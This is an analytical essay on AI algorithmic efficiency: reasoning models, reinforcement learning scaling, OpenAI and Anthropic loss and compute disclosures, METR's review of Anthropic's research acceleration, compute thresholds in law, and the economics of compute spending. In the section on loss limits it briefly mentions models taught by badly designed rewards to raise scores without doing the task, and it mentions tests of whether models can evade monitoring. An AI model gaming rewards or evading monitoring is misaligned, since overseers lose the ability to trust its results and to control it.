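The last three techniques move compute from training to use. Choosing among 100 answers makes sense for someone who needs one hard problem solved, but a company that answers millions of questions might do better to train a larger model. Tool use improved performance with almost no extra compute, but only on particular tasks.

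### Reasoning models as an efficiency gain

In 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, which was probably o1's base model, would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier models to their pre-training compute, then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score.

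On GPQA Diamond, the answer was about 9 times GPT-4o's compute. Estimates across benchmarks and model pairs ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The true gain could be higher, because the fitted curve counts gains from better methods as gains from compute, as in the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. Ho and Berg also guessed some of the pairs. For instance, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.

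Users could turn extended thinking on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made it possible to roughly separate the effects of better training and longer answers. Each contributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would be the product of two factors of about 3. Even with extended thinking off, the model wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the gain attributed to training also came from longer answers. Turning extended thinking on multiplied the output by a further 10 to 20 times.

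About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers, which provides a clear training signal. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar pattern over time. On three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved 2 to 3 times as fast as other models. The fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. More reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

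Reinforcement learning compute has also grown much faster than total training compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours, equal to 3.75% of the pre-training compute, for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

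If reinforcement learning uses 3.75% of total training compute, increasing it tenfold would raise the total by only about a third. A study that compares total compute with capability would therefore attribute nearly all the improvement to better methods, even if the method had not changed. A second tenfold increase would multiply the total by about 3.5, and the apparent gain from better methods would mostly disappear. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warns that progress may slow once reinforcement learning has caught up with the compute available.

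### Methods that change how reinforcement learning scales

To separate a better method from a longer run, Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing reinforcement learning, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics problems and measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems held back from training. For a fixed model and training set, they fitted

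$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is reinforcement learning compute, $R_0$ is the starting success rate, and $A$ is the ceiling that rate approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Some changes mainly help the model reach the ceiling sooner, such as a pipeline in which some chips generate answers while others update the model, so that fewer sit idle. The order of the training problems and the way the program averages its corrections also affected speed more than the ceiling. Other changes raised the ceiling. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities, and computing the last layer at higher precision in both raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61.

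When the ceiling moves, no single number describes the gain in efficiency. Solving the formula for the compute needed to reach a success rate $R$ gives

$$C = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{R - R_0}{A - R}\right)^{1/B}$$

Suppose both versions start at 0.20 and have the same $C_{\text{mid}}$, with $B = 1$. Raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 then cuts the compute needed to reach a success rate of 0.40 by a factor of 1.75. The factor is 5.5 at 0.50 and 19 at 0.515. At 0.52 and above the gain is undefined, because the old version can't reach those rates with any amount of compute.

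Khatri and colleagues found that methods that lead in short runs can fall behind in long ones. They combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL, fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted the next 50,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that such predictions are reliable for about a twofold extrapolation in mathematics but noisier in programming and planning. It also finds that the performance ceiling usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most researchers can afford, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits the earlier part well. A ceiling estimated from a short run is therefore uncertain.

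A larger model can also raise the ceiling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that in Khatri and colleagues' tests, a large mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This isn't a gain from a better method, because the larger model took more compute to train before reinforcement learning began.

### Byrnes's breakdown and the replies

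In a post, Byrnes tried to sort all progress in language models into five kinds. He writes that he has never trained a language model, and he revised the post heavily in February 2026 after readers criticized it.

| Kind of progress | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | The transformer, then perhaps 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year |
| Methods that make long passages practical | Probably very important, but hard to quantify |
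| Engineering for particular chips and training setups | Constant work with a ceiling |
| Better data, including distillation | Important for the best models, and the main cause of cheaper inference |
| Human feedback, reasoning, images and tools | Important, but not really measurable as efficiency |

Byrnes thinks that some estimates count engineering work twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed, then the company buys more chips and the extra communication between them lowers the figure to 40%. Engineers who restore it to 60% have made a 1.5-fold improvement. But an outside estimate that assumes 60% throughout already includes this improvement in the growth of compute, so adding it to algorithmic progress counts it again. Byrnes suspects that this partly explains why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put algorithmic progress at about 4-fold a year. One reader's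 figures, from five training runs or tests between 2019 and 2025, fit the idea that gains from using chips better have a ceiling. The chips reached between 30% and 55% of peak speed, less than a twofold range.

As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2's score on the 22 DataComp-LM tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019:

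$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600$$

The factors stand for cheaper hardware, better learning algorithms, engineering and better data. Byrnes chose them to show that his account could produce the total, so they aren't measurements. The factor of 8 for data is compatible with Patel and Han's 12, which they measured on similar tests.

One critic listed more than a dozen methods in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Gundlach replied that their study covered only 2012 to mid-2023. Byrnes raised his estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5 times to 10 times.

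The same critic pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached a given score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 needed. He took this as evidence that DeepMind had better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training dataset had about 20 times as much book text. Because both the methods and the data differed, the comparison can't show whether better methods explain the gap.

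Another reader objected to leaving reinforcement learning out of the efficiency estimates, since it lets a smaller model match a larger one. The reader added that practice problems are useless without a method for learning from them, so it makes little sense to ask which caused more of the gain. That objection is hard to answer for reasoning models, because developers get little from either the problems or the training method alone.

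### Innovation, purchased data and hidden compute

Filtering counts as innovation even though it changes the training data. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web archive, so their 12-fold gain largely reflects better ways of choosing text, which other developers can copy. But web text is finite, and stricter filters leave less of it.

Expert answers and practice environments are more like purchases, and a developer that wants to teach a model a new skill may have to pay again. Millidge puts the revenue of two data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, and Epoch AI's essay says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. This spending probably improves the best models, since companies would otherwise have little reason to continue it. But none of these studies measures how much training compute the purchased data replaces.

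Training a teacher model, generating text with it, producing longer answers and doing larger reinforcement learning runs all use compute, however a study categorizes them. Excluding longer answers from Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate leaves a factor of about 3 for reasoning training, and some of that comes from the extra tokens the model writes even with extended thinking off. Reasoning training was still a large innovation, because earlier models gained less reliably from thinking step by step. Reinforcement learning made it worth using far more compute on each answer, much as the transformer had made it worth using more compute for training.

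## What AI companies' own data show

Outsiders usually have to estimate how much compute a model took, and they can't see whether its pre-training or its later reinforcement learning improved, but the companies record both. In late 2026, OpenAI published a series of pre-training losses, two of Anthropic's co-founders published figures on Claude's losses and training compute, and METR reported on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data.

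### OpenAI's record of pre-training loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes how the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's models has changed since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures it on a fixed snapshot of its own code, as Hindustan Times reports, and keeps that code out of the training data so that models can't memorize it.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with a loss of 0.99 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and one with a loss of 0.80 gave it 45%. The series starts with GPT-3.5 because the text that GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

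Pachocki associates each level of loss with new abilities, such as fluent conversation at 0.99 and productive step-by-step reasoning at 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce important results. Pachocki expects further jumps in ability between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this account but doubts it shows that lower loss caused the new abilities, since many things about the models were improving at the same time.

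The decline in loss was very uneven. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored close to GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and that the large improvement began with GPT-5.3. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

That conclusion holds for the loss OpenAI achieved, but not necessarily for its pre-training methods. A company can make a great deal of algorithmic progress while its loss stays flat if it uses better methods to train models with less compute. If pre-training efficiency had tripled every year, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4's loss after two and three-quarter years with about a twentieth of the compute. Pachocki gives no compute figures, so his series can't show whether this happened.

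He attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Because he groups research and compute together, his explanation doesn't show how much of the improvement was algorithmic.

### Why the losses don't give a rate of efficiency

Even with compute figures, anyone converting the losses into effective compute would need to know the irreducible loss $E$. Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the weaknesses of the measure. As an illustration, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that the loss above $E$ falls in proportion to $C^{-0.178}$ when a developer balances model size and data. On that assumption, the increase in effective compute from a loss of 0.91 to one of 0.76 is

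$$\left(\frac{0.91 - E}{0.76 - E}\right)^{1/0.178}$$

| Assumed irreducible loss | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7-fold |
| 0.50 | 13-fold |
| 0.65 | About 120-fold |

The exponent comes from general text and may be wrong for code, which would widen the range further. The same fall in loss could therefore reflect either a small improvement or a very large one.

Another difficulty is that GPT-4o uses a different tokenizer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a larger vocabulary. thezvi reports a concern that the published series may not correct for the change. Loss is an average per token, and a longer token is usually harder to predict because it contains more text. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, a loss of 0.904 per new token would equal $0.904/1.10$, or about 0.82, per old token. GPT-4o would then look almost the same as GPT-4 in an uncorrected series, even though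 it predicted the text much better.

Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}$$

The result is about 0.29 for a loss of 0.80 and an average of 4 bytes per token. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies might need to report this measure. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base didn't need the correction, because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set. The model's loss was 0.819, which Suleyman described as similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

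Even when models share a tokenizer, their measured loss depends on the choice of test text. Adding more code to the training data, for example, will probably lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase more than on ordinary prose. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI and compute, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. The 2026 improvement probably reflects real progress in pre-training, since Pachocki also reports new abilities, but its size is uncertain.

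### Equal losses and unequal capabilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, responded on 4 December with loss curves for Claude. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he compared them with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

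Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, gives the index's earlier trend as 15.5 points a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 10 points higher, a rate of 15 points a year. Anthropic therefore kept up roughly its usual pace over those eight months with almost no change in pre-training loss.

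Kaplan found a similar pattern when he compared OpenAI's published losses with the same index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor AI systems better. Kaplan objected that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity.

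The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 can't all be attributed to algorithmic progress, because o3 also used far more compute for reinforcement learning and for each answer. The table shows that the extra capability didn't come from better text prediction, but it doesn't separate the effect of a better training method from that of a larger run.

Equal loss doesn't imply equal pre-training compute either. Two models may have almost the same loss because they share a base model, or because a developer trained a new base model to the same loss as the old one with far less compute. Distinguishing these cases in Kaplan's comparison would require the FLOP count for each model.

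The table also gives some support to Pachocki's view that pre-training matters. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the long reasoning training that o1 and o3 received. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. Some of that gain may have come from better post-training, but it is consistent with the idea that a stronger base model helps when later training is similar. Because later training also affects scores, loss is a poor way to compare finished models, though it is reasonable for comparing base models.

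Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss would be easy to manipulate. A developer could keep its model's loss above the limit and put the saved effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task.

### Claude models trained with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP

On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, another author of the 2020 study, wrote that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and some took much less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and said that compute remained an important basis for research.

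For comparison, $10^{26}$ FLOP is about 30 times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V3. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each as productive as those DeepSeek used, would take about 34 days to perform that much computation. A large AI company could plausibly run such a cluster, so the figure more likely reflects a choice about how to use chips than a limit on how many were available for one run.

The disclosure is useful because it comes from someone with access to the real numbers, but it gives only an upper bound, and McCandlish didn't say which models exceeded it. A ceiling of $10^{26}$ FLOP also doesn't show that training compute had stopped growing, because a developer could have gone from $10^{25}$ to $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a ninefold increase, and stayed below it.

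The total may also leave out the compute used to run any larger model that generated training text. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), notes that Anthropic has not published which new algorithms each Claude model uses or how much each algorithm helped.

If McCandlish is right that outsiders overestimate Claude's compute, some published estimates of algorithmic progress may be wrong. A researcher who assigned $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to a recent model that actually took $5 \times 10^{25}$ would miss a sixfold saving and underestimate how fast efficiency had improved. But if estimates for earlier Claude models were too high by the same factor, the errors would cancel and the yearly rate would stay the same. Anthropic would have to publish compute for models from several years to show whether they were.

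### METR's access to Anthropic

METR had much more information about Anthropic than any outside statistical study had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of its findings. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

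Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data at length. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and historical data on algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning. It also saw staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

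In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose any removals and say whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment more than METR considers ideal. Even the full evidence was hard to interpret, because much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible readings. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown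 calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

### A doubling in the rate of progress

METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two years. METR judges more broadly that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

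These figures compare two rates of growth, so they aren't yearly efficiency gains like those in earlier estimates. If capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace means squaring the yearly growth factor for effective compute. Take again a developer whose training compute grows fourfold a year and whose methods become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast and compute keeps growing at the same rate, then

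$$12^{1.9} \approx 112 = 4 \times 28$$

Algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 28-fold a year instead of threefold. That is about three times as fast on a logarithmic scale, because algorithmic progress would have to provide all of the acceleration. The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that each doubling of effective compute adds as much capability as before, a relationship that reinforcement learning may have changed. The example is therefore not an estimate for Anthropic.

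The measured acceleration depends on which models the analysis includes. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it added newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026.

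Other choices in the analysis change the result more. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative versions of METR's analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for why the 1.4 figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

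The measured acceleration also depends on when the trend is assumed to change. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its index scores, one before a chosen model's release and one after it. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that with Opus 4.5 as the chosen model, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second result relied heavily on the high score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced only two months after Opus 4.6. METR's later data make the acceleration less dependent on that one model.

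METR also cautions that the index may overstate improvement in more complicated work, because its tasks have answers that are easy to check. It adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is fairly strong, but a precise doubling is much less certain.

### Compute, AI assistance and other causes

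METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. In May 2026, before METR's review, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had reasonably suggested that the jump to Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. METR had access to the compute figures, so its finding is better evidence than a guess based on release dates and scores.

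The finding means that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain why progress sped up, not that it stayed constant or stopped helping. Compute used outside training runs could still have contributed to the speedup. A company can use extra chips to test more ideas or to run more AI agents that help its researchers. Any better methods found this way would count as algorithmic progress, even though the extra chips helped produce them.

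METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Staff reports give a much larger effect. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees answered quickly and because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. For example, suppose that half the time needed to develop a model goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to training runs that take as long as before. The overall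 speedup would be

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.85$$

A large gain for individuals is therefore compatible with a company-wide gain of less than 2.

Anthropic's statements had been more cautious than METR's. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. In September, Anthropic said it saw no sustained doubling attributable to AI.

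METR's central figures don't contradict the September statement as sharply as they first appear to. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI explains 80% of the increase, the acceleration attributable to AI is

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

That is less than a doubling, although both inputs are uncertain enough to easily allow one. METR disagreed more directly with the August report. It calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

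OpenAI gives automation a smaller role in explaining its own improvement than METR does in explaining Anthropic's. Both accounts can be right, because they concern different companies and measures. OpenAI was explaining a fall in pre-training loss, while METR was explaining a rise in benchmark scores, which also includes gains from reinforcement learning. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the data needed to compare the two accounts directly.

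Commercial interests affect what the companies disclose. OpenAI published its models' losses while proposing an industry standard based on that measure. Soon after selling shares to the public, when a reputation for efficient training was especially valuable, Anthropic published examples that count against such a standard. The selected models may therefore not be a representative sample, but this is no reason to dismiss the numbers, some of which may have helped competitors.

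### What this means for laws based on compute

California's AI safety law SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations in total. As 自由時報 points out, a highly capable model can fall below that threshold when training becomes more efficient. McCandlish's disclosure suggests this has already happened, since some of the Claude models trained with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP advanced the frontier.

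A fixed threshold covers fewer models of a given capability as methods improve. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, it falls tenfold in

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln r} \text{ years}$$

At a threefold yearly gain, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from $10^{26}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP in about 2.1 years. At a tenfold yearly gain, the same drop would take one year. Lawmakers who lower the threshold tenfold would therefore offset only a year or two of progress at these rates.

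Anthropic described a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June 2026, it began recommending a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP for models from large AI developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, though he acknowledges he can't see competitors' data. He also said that relying on the $10^{26}$ threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation.

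Compute thresholds remain practical because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before it begins. A limit on pre-training loss, as Pachocki proposes, would also account for better pre-training methods, but it would miss most gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan prefers a combination of capability tests, checks on whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside companies. Capability tests reflect improvements from every source, but developers can run them only after training a model that may already be dangerous.

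## Does better efficiency reduce or raise spending on compute?

A developer whose methods become three times as efficient can match its last model with a third of the compute, or train a better model with the same amount. It may also buy more compute than before, because each FLOP now yields a greater return. Better methods replace scaling only if developers respond by buying less compute.

In January 2025, many investors seemed to expect better efficiency to reduce spending on compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and had estimated that training V3 cost about $6 million. The share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%.

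### The argument that developers reinvest their savings

Before today's language models, Sutton (2019) concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods able to use more computation had eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge. Massive search defeated the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. General methods also prevailed in Go about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Expert knowledge helped at first but then stopped helping, while search and learning kept improving as computation got cheaper.

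Sutton's claim is about which methods last. It relies on the falling price of computation, so it could hold even if nobody's spending rose. It is also compatible with efficiency gains. Mixture of experts and better optimizers are general learning methods that get more out of each FLOP without building in human expertise like a chess player's. But if researchers tend to keep the methods that keep improving with more compute, the innovations in use today will be ones that make extra compute worth buying.

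In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 shortly after R1's release, Amodei expects efficiency gains to lead companies to spend "more, not less" on training, because a more intelligent system is so valuable. An innovation that doubles efficiency lets a company get for $5 million what used to cost $10 million. Amodei writes that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. Elsewhere in the essay he makes a weaker claim, that companies put the savings into better models at the cost they had already planned.

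Amodei guesses that efficiency improves about 4-fold a year. He starts from the 1.68-fold yearly improvement that Hernandez and Brown found in image recognition. He says their figure leaves out hardware and other efficiency gains, so his own may include cheaper chips. If it does, and chips deliver about 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar each year, the improvement from algorithms alone is about 2.9-fold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

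Amodei used the 4-fold rate to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was unsurprising. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. Normal progress would make an equally good model up to 4 times cheaper by then, and he judged V3 to be weaker by about a factor of 2 on the scaling curve. Combining the two, a cost 8 times lower would have been on trend. He also cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. The V3 run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that reported total, so its price is a poor guide to how much compute the company needed.

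Amodei had a stake in the conclusion, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and his essay defends US restrictions on chip exports to China. Those restrictions would matter less if better methods could replace chips.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

An efficiency gain can help small developers catch up and large ones move ahead at the same time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the fall in the cost of a given performance the access effect, and the rise in the performance that a given budget buys the performance effect. Their formula covers both hardware and algorithms:

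$$\text{performance} = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

Here $i$ is spending in dollars, $f_h$ converts dollars into FLOP, and $f_a$ converts FLOP into performance.

Suppose a capability needs $10^{26}$ FLOP with today's methods, and efficiency triples every year. A company that always trains with $10^{25}$ FLOP reaches the capability after 2.1 years. A smaller company with $10^{23}$ FLOP needs 6.3 years, and a university group with $10^{21}$ FLOP needs 10.5 years. By the time the smaller company reaches it, the first company's runs are equivalent to $10^{28}$ FLOP with today's methods. So when smaller developers reproduce an old capability with less compute, that doesn't show that the leaders have stopped gaining from scale.

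A ceiling on useful performance changes this. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and beyond that point a bigger budget barely improves them, so followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues also describe how the gap can widen, for example when leaders raise their budgets faster than others and keep their best methods secret. But their basic model holds each developer's spending constant, so it can't show whether developers reinvest their savings.

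### A simple model of the spending decision

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate. A developer with efficiency $A$ buys $C$ units of compute at a price $p$ each. It earns $V(AC)$, a value that depends on effective compute, so its profit is

$$V(AC) - pC$$

The developer keeps buying compute until the last unit earns exactly what it costs:

$$A\,V'(AC) = p$$

$V'$ is the value of one more unit of effective compute. Better efficiency raises $A$, which makes each chip more productive. But it also gives the developer more effective compute from the same chips, which may lower $V'$. The developer buys more compute if a 1% increase in effective compute lowers $V'$ by less than 1%, and buys less if it lowers $V'$ by more than 1%.

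Write $E$ for effective compute. For a power function $V = kE^{\theta}$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, solving for $C$ gives

$$C = \left(\frac{k\theta}{p}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\theta}} A^{\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}}$$

The exponent on $A$ is positive, so better efficiency always raises the compute bought. The table compares this case with two flatter curves.

| Value of effective compute | Compute bought varies with | Effect of tripling efficiency |
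|---|---|---|
| $kE^{0.5}$ | $A$ | 3 times as much compute |
| $kE^{0.2}$ | $A^{0.25}$ | 1.3 times as much |
| $k\ln E$ | Not affected by $A$ | No change |
| $M - kE^{-0.178}$ | $A^{-0.15}$ | 15% less |

Economists call the case where better efficiency raises spending the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

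The last row takes its exponent from the corrected Chinchilla formula. If a developer were paid in proportion to the reduction in loss, better methods would lead it to buy slightly less compute. Reinvestment therefore requires value to grow much faster than loss falls, which could happen if a small improvement in prediction opens up profitable new uses. The jumps in ability that Pachocki reports at particular levels of loss would have that effect.

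Amodei's example fits the logarithmic row. He imagines that a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If each percentage point earned $10 million, the most profitable budget would be about $87 million at any level of efficiency. Doubling efficiency would add 6 points at the same budget. A larger budget makes sense only if later points are worth more than earlier ones. Amodei thinks they are, since spending 10 times more might raise a model's skill from that of an undergraduate to that of someone with a PhD.

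Published charts make it hard to judge how quickly value flattens as compute grows. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses an OpenAI chart in which o1's mathematics scores rise smoothly with compute. The compute axis is logarithmic, so a steady rise means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

Cheaper chips have the same effect on spending as better algorithms, because total spending in this model depends only on $A/p$. Competition adds other effects. If customers pay only for the best model, a developer's income depends on its effective compute relative to its rivals'. A published method that triples everyone's efficiency doesn't change developers' relative positions, so it doesn't change their incentive to buy compute. A company that keeps its savings instead of reinvesting them will soon earn much less from its old model, because competition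 keeps lowering the price of a fixed capability.

### What developers spent

Before DeepSeek, spending on flagship models rose while the cost of matching older ones fell. Pilz and colleagues report that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, about 22 times the GPT-3 figure.

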